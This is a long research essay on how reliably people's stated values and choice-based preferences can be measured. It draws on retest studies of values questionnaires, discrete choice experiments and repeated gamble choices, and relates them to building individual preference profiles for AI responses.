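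People's two orderings, made a few minutes apart, agreed far more than two strangers' orderings would, and this was probably true even when the labels had changed. A high tau could also arise if most people shared the same order, but the averages and spreads that Lee, Soutar and Louviere report for 404 people who took their best-worst survey imply that two strangers' profiles correlate at about 0.25, equivalent to a tau of roughly 0.16.

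### Why the middle moves

In the ranking experiment, the value in first place changed 54 percent of the time and the value in tenth place 62 percent of the time. The value in sixth place changed most often, at 81 percent. If people had answered at random, each of these figures would have been 90 percent.

The main reason is that values in the middle are close together. Among people who completed one task of each kind with the same labels, the average best-worst scores of the values they ranked first and second differed by 0.40, and those of the values they ranked ninth and tenth by 0.38. Other neighbours differed by 0.11 on average. In a random utility model, such as Jacoby's account of value choices, errors of the same size reverse a close pair much more often than a distant one. Position also matters, because a value in sixth place can move up or down, but a value in first place can only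 fall.

Best-worst scaling avoids some of this instability because it doesn't ask participants to order the values between the most and least important. On average, participants never picked 2.3 of the ten values as either most or least important, and these all scored zero. A value picked once as most important and once as least important also scores zero, so the score alone doesn't show whether a participant never picked a value or judged it inconsistently.

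Earlier research also found that values ranked in the middle were less stable. Hollen (1967), in *The Stability of Values and Value Systems*, had students rank two lists of values and rank them again seven weeks later. On both lists, values near the top and bottom moved less than those in between. He concluded that the rankings were reliable enough for comparing groups but not for correlating individuals' scores.

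### What a change of label does

Changing the labels cut the agreement between best-worst surveys from 0.82 to 0.41, even though the surveys were minutes apart and every participant had first read a table that matched each name with its examples.

One explanation is that a value's name and its examples measured different things. Someone may care a lot about "security" when they take it to mean a safe home and a steady income, but much less about cleanliness, national security and social order. Both answers could be settled and accurate. The group averages fit this explanation. In both tasks, participants considered benevolence more important when they saw its examples, and security more important when they saw its name. For each of the ten values, switching between name and examples shifted the average in the same direction in both tasks.

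The other explanation is that people partly constructed their preferences when asked. If so, Maya has no settled position on security, and the words on the screen determine what comes to mind. The group averages don't rule this out, because the same words could bring similar thoughts to most people's minds. The high agreement with unchanged labels doesn't rule it out either, because someone who constructs an answer from the same words a few minutes later will probably reach the same result.

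A longer experiment could help separate the explanations by having participants answer with both sets of labels in March and again in April. If they hold settled views about two slightly different things, each set's April profile should match its March profile, while agreement between the sets stays low. If they construct their answers afresh each time, agreement within each set should also fall, because they will have forgotten their earlier answers and have other things on their minds.

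There is some evidence that people's answers reflect more than a passing response to the question. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* compared people's reports of their own values with reports by others who described them, and found that the informants' reports were no less stable over three years than the self-reports. However, an informant may also be repeating a fixed impression.

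Both explanations give a developer reason to describe each value in several ways and average the answers. Rating questionnaires already do this to some extent, and their results show how much answers to different descriptions of the same value can differ. *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life* used a 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, whose scales ranged in internal consistency from 0.43 for tradition to 0.77 for stimulation. Each of these two scales has two items, so the Spearman-Brown formula implies that answers to the two descriptions correlated at only about 0.27 for tradition and about 0.63 for stimulation. Longer explanations do not reliably help. When Hollen added defining phrases to make the values clearer, the rankings became less reliable.

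### Weeks, years and decades

Liang and colleagues compared the order of each person's values between tests. Most retests over longer periods instead take one value at a time and measure whether the people who scored highest on it still do so later. Priorities that most people share can't raise this second correlation, so it is the stricter test of whether a profile distinguishes one person from another.

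Leijen and colleagues followed 1,599 Dutch adults for 12 years and scored nine of Schwartz's values from ratings of 27 items. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart, using a best-worst survey of 20 more narrowly defined values. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, gave the Portrait Values Questionnaire to 270 people in their twenties. Two other studies combined the ten values into the four broad groups on Schwartz's circle. *Measuring the four higher-order values in Schwartz's theory* used a 17-item questionnaire, and *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* followed Germans from their late twenties.

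| Study | Measure | Interval | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the four higher-order values* | Questionnaire, four broad groups | 1 year | 0.65 to 0.69 |
| Leijen and colleagues | Ratings, nine values | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 |
| Lake and colleagues | Best-worst, 20 values | 2 years | 0.55 |
| *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* | Openness to change only | About 3.5 years | 0.54 to 0.67 |
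| Vecchione and colleagues | Ratings, ten values | 4 years | 0.69, then 0.77 |
| Leijen and colleagues | Ratings, nine values | 12 years | 0.44 |

The Dutch figures fall remarkably little. If values drifted quickly, a correlation of 0.53 after a year or two would be close to zero after 12. Suppose instead that measurement error is constant and that real differences between people fade by a fixed proportion each year. The figures then imply a reliability of about 0.55, and true values that still correlate at about 0.80 after 12 years. Most of the disagreement between two surveys a year apart would be measurement error, or changes of mood and circumstance that come and go within the year. (The 1,599 people were the quarter of the original panel who answered every survey, and may have been unusually steady.)

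Some of the change is real. *The Structure of Value Change*, which reports four longitudinal studies, found that conflicting values tend to move in opposite directions within a person and compatible values in the same direction. The order of values also changed more among younger Dutch participants. The within-person correlation between orderings of the nine values over the 12 years averaged 0.61 overall, 0.48 for those born from 1980 onwards and 0.64 for baby-boomers.

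Agreement within one sitting is therefore weak evidence of agreement on another day. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.82 is equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.96. Yet *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* reports correlations of only 0.60 to 0.69 for the four parts of a different values questionnaire after five weeks. Other questionnaires show similar correlations after a year or more. The measures differ too much for a precise comparison, but much of the loss in agreement seems to happen within weeks. One likely reason is that people remember their earlier answers when they repeat a test in the same sitting. A developer who tests a profile twice in one session will probably overestimate how well it would reproduce a month later.

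The values a person considers important tend to be more stable than those they consider unimportant. Lake and colleagues estimated the two-year correlation separately at different levels of importance. Across the 20 values, it averaged 0.77 around the 80th percentile of importance but only about 0.35 around the 20th. They argue that measurement error is unlikely to explain this, because error in best-worst scores should be greatest in the middle, whereas stability rose steadily from bottom to top. Benevolence and security, which almost everyone considered important, were exceptions.

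### Ratings or forced choices

These long-term figures don't show that rating questionnaires give steadier individual profiles than forced choices. The best-worst survey's 0.55 is close to the Dutch ratings' 0.53. Higher figures are partly due to averaging more answers per score, as in the scores for the four broad groups. Lake and colleagues also found an average correlation of 0.75 for personality traits, which the same Australians rated on ordinary scales. But traits are not values, and each trait score averaged four ratings.

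A direct comparison using faces, rather than values, favours forced choices. In *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*, Burton and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned people to rate about 30 faces from 1 to 9 or to pick the most and least extreme faces from small sets, then tested them again four to six days later. The average correlation between a person's two sets of scores was higher for best-worst choices than for ratings, both for distinctiveness (0.66 versus 0.53) and for trustworthiness (0.76 versus 0.63). Participants rated each face only once per session but saw it in five or six best-worst sets, so the advantage may come from repetition as much as from the type of question. However, sessions took about seven minutes with either method, so the extra repetition is still a benefit of best-worst scaling.

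Scores from forced choices are hard to compare between people. Every best-worst question adds one point to one value and takes one from another, so each person's scores add up to zero. Maya may care intensely about all ten values and Tom hardly about any, but if they rank the values in the same order, they can receive identical scores. If Maya scores higher than Tom on security, she may care more about security or less about the other values. The constraint also distorts correlations between values. When ten scores with equal variances always sum to zero, the average correlation between them must be −1/9, even if the values are unrelated.

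Ratings usually have this problem too, because researchers subtract each person's average rating to correct for people who call everything important, which makes the ratings relative. Lee, Soutar and Louviere warn that this correction may remove real differences along with the bias. Burton and colleagues suggest adding anchor questions, which fix a point that means the same for everyone. If people are comparing how trustworthy faces look, the question might be whether a person looks trustworthy enough to lend money to.

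A profile inferred from choices between AI responses has a natural zero point, because a feature with zero weight doesn't affect the person's choice. Maya's weights for directness and caution can both be high, since neither has to fall when the other rises. Comparisons between her and Tom should still use the ratios of their weights.

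## Retests of stated-preference surveys in health and environmental economics

Questionnaires about life values show which values people put first, but not how much of one they would give up for another. Economists need to know this to estimate what cleaner rivers or better hospital care are worth to people, because these have no market price. They usually use discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between options described by a few features, often including a cost. Each person makes perhaps 4 to 16 such choices, and economists then fit a random utility model to estimate the feature weights that best explain the choices.

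Stated-preference surveys resemble the way developers build value profiles, and several research teams have retested the same people on the same tasks up to two years later.

### From choices to prices

Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, surveyed people in central Germany about wind power. One of their tasks offered these programmes:

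| | Programme A | Programme B | Programme C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of wind farms | Large | Small | Large |
| Maximum turbine height | 200 m | 110 m | 110 m |
| Loss of red kites (a bird of prey) | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Minimum distance from homes | 750 m | 1,100 m | 1,500 m |
| Monthly surcharge on power bill | €0 | €6 | €1 |

In the fitted model, moving turbines from 750 to 1,500 metres away adds 0.416 to a programme's score, and each euro of surcharge subtracts 0.223. The surcharge that exactly cancels the benefit is the average willingness to pay for the extra distance:

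willingness to pay = 0.416 / 0.223 ≈ €1.90 a month

Like other ratios of weights, this one doesn't depend on how erratically people choose. But when the price weight in its denominator is close to zero, a small error in that weight changes the ratio a lot.

### The same task twice in one survey

The quickest way to check reliability is to repeat an earlier task in the same survey. Kumar, Tele and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, in which 153 participants in Nairobi chose one of two packages of care or neither. Only 57.9 percent gave the same answer both times.

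Few participants chose neither package (4 percent the first time and 8 percent the second), so unrelated answers would have matched at least 45 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if people had picked at random among the three possible answers. The result is less than a quarter of the way from that 45 percent baseline to perfect agreement.

Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, found much higher consistency in Switzerland. Each task again offered two options and the choice of no change, this time for removing traces of chemicals from waste water. When 250 people saw their first task again a few tasks later, 80 percent gave the same answer, against roughly 41 percent expected by chance. The Kenyan packages had eight features and the Swiss options four, which may explain some of the gap.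 However, each study repeated only one task per person, and if that task was a close call, consistency would be low even among careful people.

### The same survey weeks or months later

Retests with different numbers of options are easier to compare using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

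Liebe and colleagues repeated all five of their tasks after 11 months. They also summarise three earlier health studies, on treatment for knee injuries, social care for older people and arthritis medicine. In *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, Mørkbak and Olsen asked 25 people in Copenhagen to choose between bags of apples. One of each person's 12 choices was binding, which gave participants a reason to answer carefully.

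| Subject | People retested | Options per task | Interval | Same choice | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries | Most of 585 | 2 | 2 weeks | 86% | 0.65 |
| Apples | 25 | 3 | 2 weeks | 79% | 0.62 |
| Social care | 47 | 2 | 11 to 60 days | 82% | 0.64 |
| Arthritis medicine | 145 | 2 | Up to 4 months | 76% | Not given |
| Waste water | 131 | 3 | 6 months | 63% | About 0.38 |
| Wind power | 172 | 3 | 11 months | 59% | 0.38 |
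| Waste water | 131 | 3 | 24 months | 59% | About 0.30 |

The waste-water kappas are estimates based on the published popularity of each option. Brouwer and colleagues also cite a figure of 57 percent after a year from *Temporal stability of preferences and willingness to pay for natural areas* (Schaafsma, Brouwer and colleagues, 2014).

Agreement is lower after longer intervals, but drift in people's preferences may not be the cause. The long intervals all come from environmental surveys, where people may have thought less about the subject to begin with. Comparisons within a single study are more useful. The knee-injury researchers repeated some tasks immediately and others after two weeks, and agreement was 86 percent both times. In the Swiss study, answers to the first task matched 80 percent of the time within the survey, 66 percent after six months and 64 percent after two years. Steady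 drift would have caused a larger drop between six months and two years.

Agreement therefore falls within the first six months and drops little after that. As with the questionnaires about life values, the likely reasons are that people remember their earlier answers, which makes the 80 percent too high, and that passing moods and circumstances affect what they choose. The 2008 financial crisis fell between Liebe and colleagues' two surveys, so they looked for outside causes of change. Neither the crisis's effects on respondents nor changes in respondents' finances predicted who would answer differently.

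### Did the average weights change?

The three health studies found no significant change in their average weights. Neither did Mørkbak and Olsen, but their study had only 25 people and could have missed large changes. Their estimated premium for red apples over a mix of colours rose from 41 to 74 kroner a kilo, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The environmental studies provide weaker evidence of stability. Liebe and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that all the weights had stayed the same, although willingness to pay changed significantly for only one of eight improvements. Willingness to pay for extra distance from homes fell from about €1.90 to €0.90 a month. *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management*, a study of beach erosion with two retests, states that earlier retests generally found significant differences in both preferences and willingness to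 pay.

Brouwer and colleagues found mostly stable weights but unstable willingness to pay. Among the 131 people who completed all three surveys, average willingness to pay for a national clean-up fell from 103 to 77 francs a year in the first six months. Among all 304 people in the first retest, it rose from 106 to 141 francs over the same period. Because the two groups overlap, a change in public values can't easily explain why their averages moved in opposite directions. The estimates more likely depend heavily on who answered.

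*A systematic review of the reliability and validity of discrete choice experiments* (Rakotonarivo, Schaafsma and Hockley, 2016) covered 107 environmental studies. Of 87 tests of reliability, 45 percent found a significant difference. Most of these tests compared separate groups, often with slightly different surveys, so the results reflect the influence of wording and design more than whether individuals stay the same. They still matter for developers, because a developer's wording could affect every profile in the same way.

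### Coarse answers repeat better than fine ones

In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, Hollinghurst, Banks and colleagues (2016) asked 48 British patients the same questions two weeks apart. Forty-seven gave the same answer about whether they would have a test. Of the 43 who twice answered a question about what they would pay, 25 chose the same price band. Only 14 of 42 gave the same exact amount, and all 14 had picked a round number such as £100 or £300.

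The yes-or-no result is less impressive than it looks, because 88 percent of people in the main survey wanted the test. Even so, the pattern suggests a profile may be right about the direction of a preference but unreliable about its strength.

Similarly, people in the wind-power study were somewhat more consistent about whether to pay than about which programme to pay for. They made the same choice between the free programme and the paid ones both times in 75 percent of cases, a kappa of 0.46. When they chose a paid programme both times, it was the same one in 68 percent of cases, a kappa of only 0.35.

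Consistent answers may also reveal little about how people make trade-offs. *An empirical comparison of methods for analyzing correlated data* (Cheng, Pullenayegum and colleagues, 2012) used a survey in which 468 Canadians chose between bowel-cancer tests and then said whether they would take the one they preferred. Across all ten tasks, 48 percent always said yes and 15 percent always said no. On a retest of that question, these people would look perfectly reliable, but their answers would not show how they weigh pain against accuracy.

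Asking people how sure they are can help identify answers that they are likely to change. In the Swiss study, greater certainty predicted repeating a choice over all three intervals, while age, income and education did not. Mørkbak and Olsen found no such effect on average, but their sample was very small. In their study, 68 percent of participants couldn't say whether they had changed any answers.

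### Learning and fatigue

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that later answers are as good as earlier ones, but they could be better if people work out what they want as they go along, or worse if people get tired.

Some evidence suggests that respondents learn to choose more consistently. Brouwer and colleagues cite an experiment by Brown and colleagues (2008) in which the share of inconsistent choices fell from 15 percent at the start to about half that after 30 repetitions. In the arthritis study, agreement rose from 76 percent at the second interview to 87 percent at the third.

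Liebe and colleagues also report a small learning effect, with 14 percent less random variation in the second survey. But allowing random variation to differ between the two surveys improved their model's log-likelihood by only 0.18, which is well within chance. The Swiss surveys also showed no significant change in random variation, and Mørkbak and Olsen found no sign that the first task was less repeatable than the others.

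Fatigue is harder to measure, partly because tired people may drop out. When the Swiss team tested its survey, people who had done only six tasks complained of fatigue at the prospect of a second series. In the final version, people repeated their first answer 82 percent of the time when the task reappeared fourth and 75 percent when it reappeared seventh. The difference could reflect fatigue, fading memory or better-informed second answers, or it could be chance, since there were only about 60 people per position.

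A developer could separate these effects by repeating one task early in a long session and another late, with the same number of tasks between each task and its repeat. If answers agree more often late in the session, learning probably outweighs fatigue. The tasks should be equally difficult, and their order should vary between people. Fatigue may well set in sooner with chatbot responses than in these surveys, because reading two full responses takes longer than comparing a few rows in a table.

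### Why averages survive when answers change

Suppose 1,000 people choose between A and B. Half have an 80 percent chance of picking A, and the other half have a 40 percent chance. About 600 people will pick A. If they all answer again, the number picking A will probably be within about 40 of the first total, but only about 60 percent of people will give the same answer twice. Around 200 people will switch from A to B and another 200 from B to A, so the changes cancel out in the total.

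The wind-power survey had similar results. People changed 355 of their 860 choices, yet no programme's share of the choices changed by more than three percentage points. The average weights can also shift without much effect on predictions. For the task shown earlier, the weights from both surveys imply that 63 percent of people who reject Programme A will prefer C to B, even though the weight on 1,500 metres almost halved between the first survey and the second.

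*Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, a Lebanese study of how people value health states, shows the same contrast in a retest of 21 people. The values they gave three to four weeks after their first interviews differed by less than 0.01 on average, but six people reversed the order of the two worst states.

Errors in individual weights also cancel out when averaged across people. With 12 pairwise comparisons, the standard error of one person's weight is at least 0.58, but the average across 1,000 such people can have a standard error of about 0.02. A stable average therefore can't show that individuals' weights are stable, or even that individuals have settled preferences.

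### One person's weights from a dozen tasks

Economists and market researchers usually estimate individual weights with mixed logit or hierarchical Bayes. Both methods assume that weights vary across the population according to some distribution, typically a bell curve, and use everyone's choices to estimate its centre and spread.

To fit a mixed logit model, a computer tries many possible sets of weights. For each set, it multiplies together the probabilities of one person's choices. It averages these products over the population distribution, then adjusts the distribution to make everyone's choices as probable as possible. Brouwer and colleagues used 1,000 trial values in this procedure.

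The computer estimates Maya's own weights by working out which members of that population would have been likely to choose as she did. Suppose she picks the more cautious response in 9 of 12 otherwise equal pairs, and the population has only three caution weights.

| Caution weight | Share of population | Probability of Maya's choices | Probability that this is her weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.00116 | 70% |
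| 0 | 50% | 0.00024 | 30% |
| −1 | 25% | 0.000003 | 0.2% |

The last column is the product of the previous two, rescaled to add up to 100 percent. Averaging the three possible weights using those probabilities gives her estimated weight, 0.70. Her choices alone would give 1.10, and the population average is 0, so the method has shrunk her estimate toward the population average.

Hierarchical Bayes reaches a similar answer by alternating between two steps. The computer draws plausible weights for each person given the current guess about the population, then draws a new guess about the population given everyone's weights. After thousands of rounds, it averages each person's draws. Unlike the simplest version of mixed logit, this method also accounts for uncertainty about the population.

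The more people differ, the more Maya's own choices contribute to her estimate. With the moderate differences used earlier (a standard deviation of 0.5) and 12 pairwise comparisons, her choices contribute at most 43 percent, and the rest comes from the population. Tasks with three options can provide about a third more information, which would raise her share to 50 percent. With only five such tasks, as in the wind-power survey, her share would be at most 29 percent. If people differ twice as much, her choices in 12 pairwise comparisons would contribute up to 75 percent.

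The population's contribution to an individual estimate can also be wrong. Brouwer and colleagues assumed that price weights follow a bell curve, and estimated a mean of −0.013 per franc and a standard deviation of 0.028. Taken literally, this means 32 percent of people would prefer a higher water bill, other things being equal. Many respondents probably ignored the price, and the curve had to extend past zero to fit them. Any individual estimate based on that curve would have the same problem.

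Kumar and colleagues' model seems to have failed more seriously. Its weight on having eight therapy sessions instead of four had a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 122 across participants. Log-odds that large would make nearly every choice certain, but 42 percent of participants changed their answer when a task was repeated. The model had ten weights that varied between people, and each person completed only ten tasks, so the apparently strong and varied tastes were probably noise.

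### Holdout tests

Researchers can check individual weights with a holdout task, whose answers they leave out when fitting the model and then try to predict. *Preferences of women for maternal healthcare services in low-income and middle-income countries*, a review of choice experiments, describes a common version in which everyone gets the same task.

Revelt and Train tested their estimates for electricity customers on each person's last choice among four suppliers. Using only the population distribution, the model assigned an average probability of about 35 percent to the supplier each customer chose. Adding the customer's earlier choices raised this to over 50 percent, so about a dozen tasks can provide useful information about an individual. But the predictions improved for only about three quarters of customers and got worse for the rest.

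People's inconsistency limits the score here too. If 80 percent of answers match when a three-option task is repeated in the same survey, even a perfect profile could predict at most about 89 percent of single answers. The test also can't show whether preferences persist over time when the holdout task comes from the same sitting, as it did for the electricity customers.

Consistent answers on a retest do not show what people would do when their choices have consequences. Rakotonarivo and colleagues found 11 comparisons of hypothetical choices with choices involving real payments. None supported the hypothetical results as they stood, although some studies removed the difference by adjusting the data or by warning people beforehand that hypothetical choices can differ from real ones.

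### When an average is enough

Many researchers in this field are not troubled by changed answers. Liebe and colleagues argue that counting identical choices is too strict a test, because random utility models assume that people's choices vary, and that comparing fitted weights and willingness to pay is better. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol* is a plan for a study of how people value health gains in different age groups. It similarly argues that individual consistency matters less to decision makers than whether a repeat of the study would reach the same overall findings.

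This is a good defence when a government is choosing one policy for everybody, but not when an AI system acts on each person's own profile. In the example with 1,000 people, a system that followed everyone's first answer would get the total right because the errors cancel. But 400 people would choose differently if asked again, and each person would still be affected by an error in their own answer.

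In the Kenyan study, participants preferred eight sessions to four on average, and the result was highly significant, yet the model implies that only 52 percent of them held that preference. A clinic that can offer only one programme might reasonably choose eight sessions, but someone advising one patient would learn almost nothing from the average about which that patient prefers.

Liebe and colleagues' argument applies here in part. Changed answers may be only noise, so a fair test would compare each person's weights from the first survey with their weights from the second. The German, Swiss and Danish studies do not report this comparison. Liebe and colleagues, like Mørkbak and Olsen, found little sign that people differed in their weights for particular features, so individual profiles from their data would have been close to the average. Their surveys were also too short for this test.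 With moderate differences in taste between people, weights estimated separately from two sets of five three-option tasks would correlate at no more than about 0.29, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

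## Repeated choices between gambles

Surveys usually collect about a dozen choices from each person, which is too few to test the choice model for any one person. Experiments with gambles have collected hundreds. Gambles also have few features, mainly prizes and the chances of winning them, so a model can include nearly all of them. If fixed weights plus random noise can't describe how Maya chooses between simple bets, we have less reason to expect them to describe how she chooses between chatbot responses.

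### One person's odds of taking a bet

In 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee published an experiment in which they offered Harvard students and National Guardsmen the same small dice bets many times. In a typical bet, a person risked 5 cents for a prize that varied. As the prize grew, a person's acceptance rate rose gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 100 percent.

Mosteller and Nogee looked for the prize that the person accepted half the time, and took it to be just large enough to make up for the risk. Suppose Maya has one chance in three of winning and accepts half the time when the prize is 12 cents. If losing 5 cents counts as −1, the value u of winning 12 cents satisfies

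(1/3) × u + (2/3) × (−1) = 0, so u = 2

Because each curve came from one person, pooling people with different fixed tastes can't explain the gradual rise. But almost any model predicts that people accept a better offer more often, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a single score for each option governs all of a person's choices.

### Preferences that go in circles

If each option has a single score, preferences can't be circular. In 1969, Amos Tversky tried to produce circular preferences with five gambles. The first offered 7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00. Each later gamble added one chance and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered 11 chances in 24 of winning $4.00. Participants saw the chances as shaded parts of a disc, without numbers. Neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win, so people might choose the one with the larger prize. But the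 difference in chances between the first and last gambles was obvious, so they might choose the last over the first.

Tversky selected eight students who had seemed prone to circular preferences in a screening session, and each of them chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair. Several usually preferred the larger prize when the two gambles were adjacent in order of prize size, yet usually preferred the gamble with the smallest prize to the one with the largest.

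Repetition was essential because a single round of choices can be circular by chance. Someone who tosses a coin for each of three pairs makes circular choices (such as A over B, B over C and C over A) a quarter of the time. With five gambles, the ten coin tosses form a consistent order only 12 percent of the time. Tversky therefore tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that a person who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also picks A over C at least half the time.

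Michel Regenwetter and colleagues objected in 2011 that someone can fail this test without ever having circular preferences. Suppose Maya's order of preference is A-B-C a third of the time, B-C-A a third of the time and C-A-B the rest. Her preferences are transitive at every moment, but she picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. Regenwetter's alternative is a mixture model, in which a person may hold any transitive order at any moment. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* gives the condition that the choice probabilities must then meet for every three options:

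P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

With up to five options, choices that meet this condition always fit the mixture model. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed data from Tversky's study and more than 20 others, and found that many of the data sets were consistent with transitive preferences. The brain-damage study applied the condition to people who chose 15 times between each pair of five items, and concluded that its patients' preferences were unstable but transitive.

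The choice of test can change how researchers classify a person. In their commentary *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) argue that a brain-imaging study labelled people intransitive using an index that was not based on a model of choice. They reclassified the participants using both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model.

These results offer only limited support for value profiles. Suppose Maya picks A over B 80 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires her to pick A over C at least 50 percent of the time, and the mixture model requires at least 60 percent. The Bradley-Terry model requires 94 percent, because it multiplies the two odds of 4 to 1 to get 16 to 1. If she picks A over C 70 percent of the time, her choices pass both tests of transitivity but don't fit the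 model used to build her profile. The mixture model also lets her order of preference change from one moment to the next, so choices that fit it aren't evidence of a fixed set of weights. And with 20 answers per pair, each percentage has a standard error of up to 11 points, so slightly circular preferences can go undetected.

Some circles may be real. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes experiments by Butler and Pogrebna, who concluded that their participants' circles reflected intransitive preferences and not noise. They used sets of gambles in which each one is likely to beat the next. For example:

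| Gamble | Pays | Beats |
|---|---|---|
| A | £3 for certain | B, 60% of the time |
| B | £5 with 40% chance, otherwise £2 | C, 64% of the time |
| C | £4 with 60% chance, otherwise £1 | A, 60% of the time |

Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, even with no noise in their choices. No fixed scores can describe these choices, although the person follows a simple rule perfectly. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* calls violations of transitivity relatively scarce, but recommends reporting how many triplets are circular whenever pairwise choices are turned into a ranking. A developer could report the same for a value profile.

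### Hundreds of answers from one person

Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked people the same 100 pairwise questions on two occasions and compared models of each person's choices. The simplest serious model was expected utility, which scores a gamble by multiplying the value of each prize by its probability and adding the results. The alternatives add parameters, for example to account for people giving too much weight to small probabilities. For many participants, Hey and Orme could not show that several of these alternatives were better than expected utility.

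When experiments repeat a choice between gambles, people commonly change their answer on 15 to 30 percent of the repeated questions. If every question were equally stable, people would give their usual answer 82 to 92 percent of the time.

Hundreds of answers may not identify the right model, because rival models tend to disagree about choices between gambles that the person finds almost equally attractive. Suppose one model predicts that Maya will pick A on such a question 55 percent of the time and another predicts 45 percent. Choosing between the models with 95 percent confidence takes about 270 answers to questions like this. Other questions hardly help, because both models predict nearly the same answers.

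Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, asked people the same questions in five rounds to test whether practice would make their choices more consistent. For some people, the noise faded and one model emerged as the best fit. Other people's choices stayed noisy, and their preferences remained hard to identify.

Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) report in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* that Hey's participants gave the same answer in neighbouring rounds 89.8 percent of the time. In their own first experiment, 155 people chose from each of 47 pairs four times in one session, and any two of a person's answers to the same pair matched 80.7 percent of the time.

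Spicer and colleagues suspected that changes in question order caused some of the inconsistency, since recent gambles can affect how good the next one looks. Repeating the questions in the same order made no difference to consistency. However, the odds that two answers matched fell by about 16 percent for each additional round between them, which points to fading memory or a gradual change in how people choose.

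Participants became more consistent as the session went on, mostly after the first round. Their choices increasingly followed simple rules of thumb and moved no closer to expected value or expected utility. The kidney studies did not settle whether people who relied more and more on one feature were learning their values or taking a shortcut, and this experiment makes the shortcut more plausible. A profile built late in a long session may therefore be more repeatable without being more accurate.

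### Similar options and Luce's model

Luce's model, of which Bradley-Terry is the two-option case, fails most clearly when some options are much easier to compare than others. Suppose Maya chooses between these bets:

- A is a 50 percent chance of £10.
- A+ is a 50 percent chance of £10.50.
- B is £4 for certain.

She picks gamble A over the certain money, B, half the time. A+ is the same gamble with a prize 50p larger, so she picks it over A 98 percent of the time, with an occasional slip. But the extra 50p hardly affects whether she would rather gamble or take the certain money, so she picks A+ over B only 52 percent of the time. Luce's model can't produce all three percentages. Under that model, if she picks A+ over A by 49 to 1 and picks A and B equally often, she must also pick A+ over B by 49 to 1, or 98 percent of the time.

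A program can still fit the model to her answers. With equal numbers of each pair, the best-fitting scores give these predictions:

| Pair | Maya's actual choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 98% | 81% |
| A+ over B | 52% | 69% |
| A over B | 50% | 33% |

Every prediction is wrong by 17 points, and more answers would only increase the program's confidence in the same wrong scores. A model that kept the amount of noise in her choices constant but let similar options share that noise would predict better, because whatever makes A more attractive at a given moment usually makes A+ more attractive too.

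The failure also makes her weights depend on which pairs she sees. Her choices between A+ and A imply that 50p adds 3.9 to a bet's log-odds, but her choices involving B imply that it adds only 0.08. A developer measuring directness might show Maya pairs of responses that differ only in how direct they are. If she compares responses as she compares these bets, the weight inferred from those pairs will be much too large for responses that differ in many ways, and a retest with the same kinds of pairs won't reveal the error.

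Experiments suggest that ease of comparison does matter. Hey (1999), in *Comparing Theories*, left pairs like A+ and A out of one experiment because earlier participants had virtually never chosen the worse gamble. In another, people attending an economics congress ranked 11 gambles and surprisingly often put a gamble below a plainly worse one. Hey interprets this to mean that people avoid such mistakes only when they are obvious.

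Hey also compares two ways of modelling mistakes. In one, noise affects how attractive each gamble seems, so people make more mistakes when the decision is close, and the frequency of each answer shows how strong a preference is. In the other, people make mistakes at a fixed rate on every question, so their answers show only which option they prefer, and many different sets of weights fit equally well. The size of the noise varied considerably between people, so assuming the same noise for everyone will make some people's profiles look more certain than they are.

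### Choice tasks against self-reports

Researchers can also study people's attitudes to risk by asking about them directly. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, compared 39 measures in 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36. Some were questions about how willing people were to take risks, and others were about how often they smoked, gambled or took other risks. The rest were tasks, most with real money at stake, such as choosing between lotteries or deciding how far to pump up a simulated balloon.

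Six months later, 109 people repeated all the measures. The average correlation between their first and second scores was 0.68 for self-reported willingness, 0.65 for reported behaviour and 0.46 for the tasks. The correlation was 0.85 for a general factor that combined what the measures had in common, but the tasks contributed almost nothing to that factor.

Scores on different tasks were also barely correlated, with an average correlation of 0.08. Unreliability explains only part of this low correlation. If two tasks each have a reliability of 0.46, correcting for measurement error raises a correlation of 0.08 to about 0.17. Frey and colleagues suggest that people construct their preferences in response to each task's format, but draw on memories of real decisions when they answer self-report questions.

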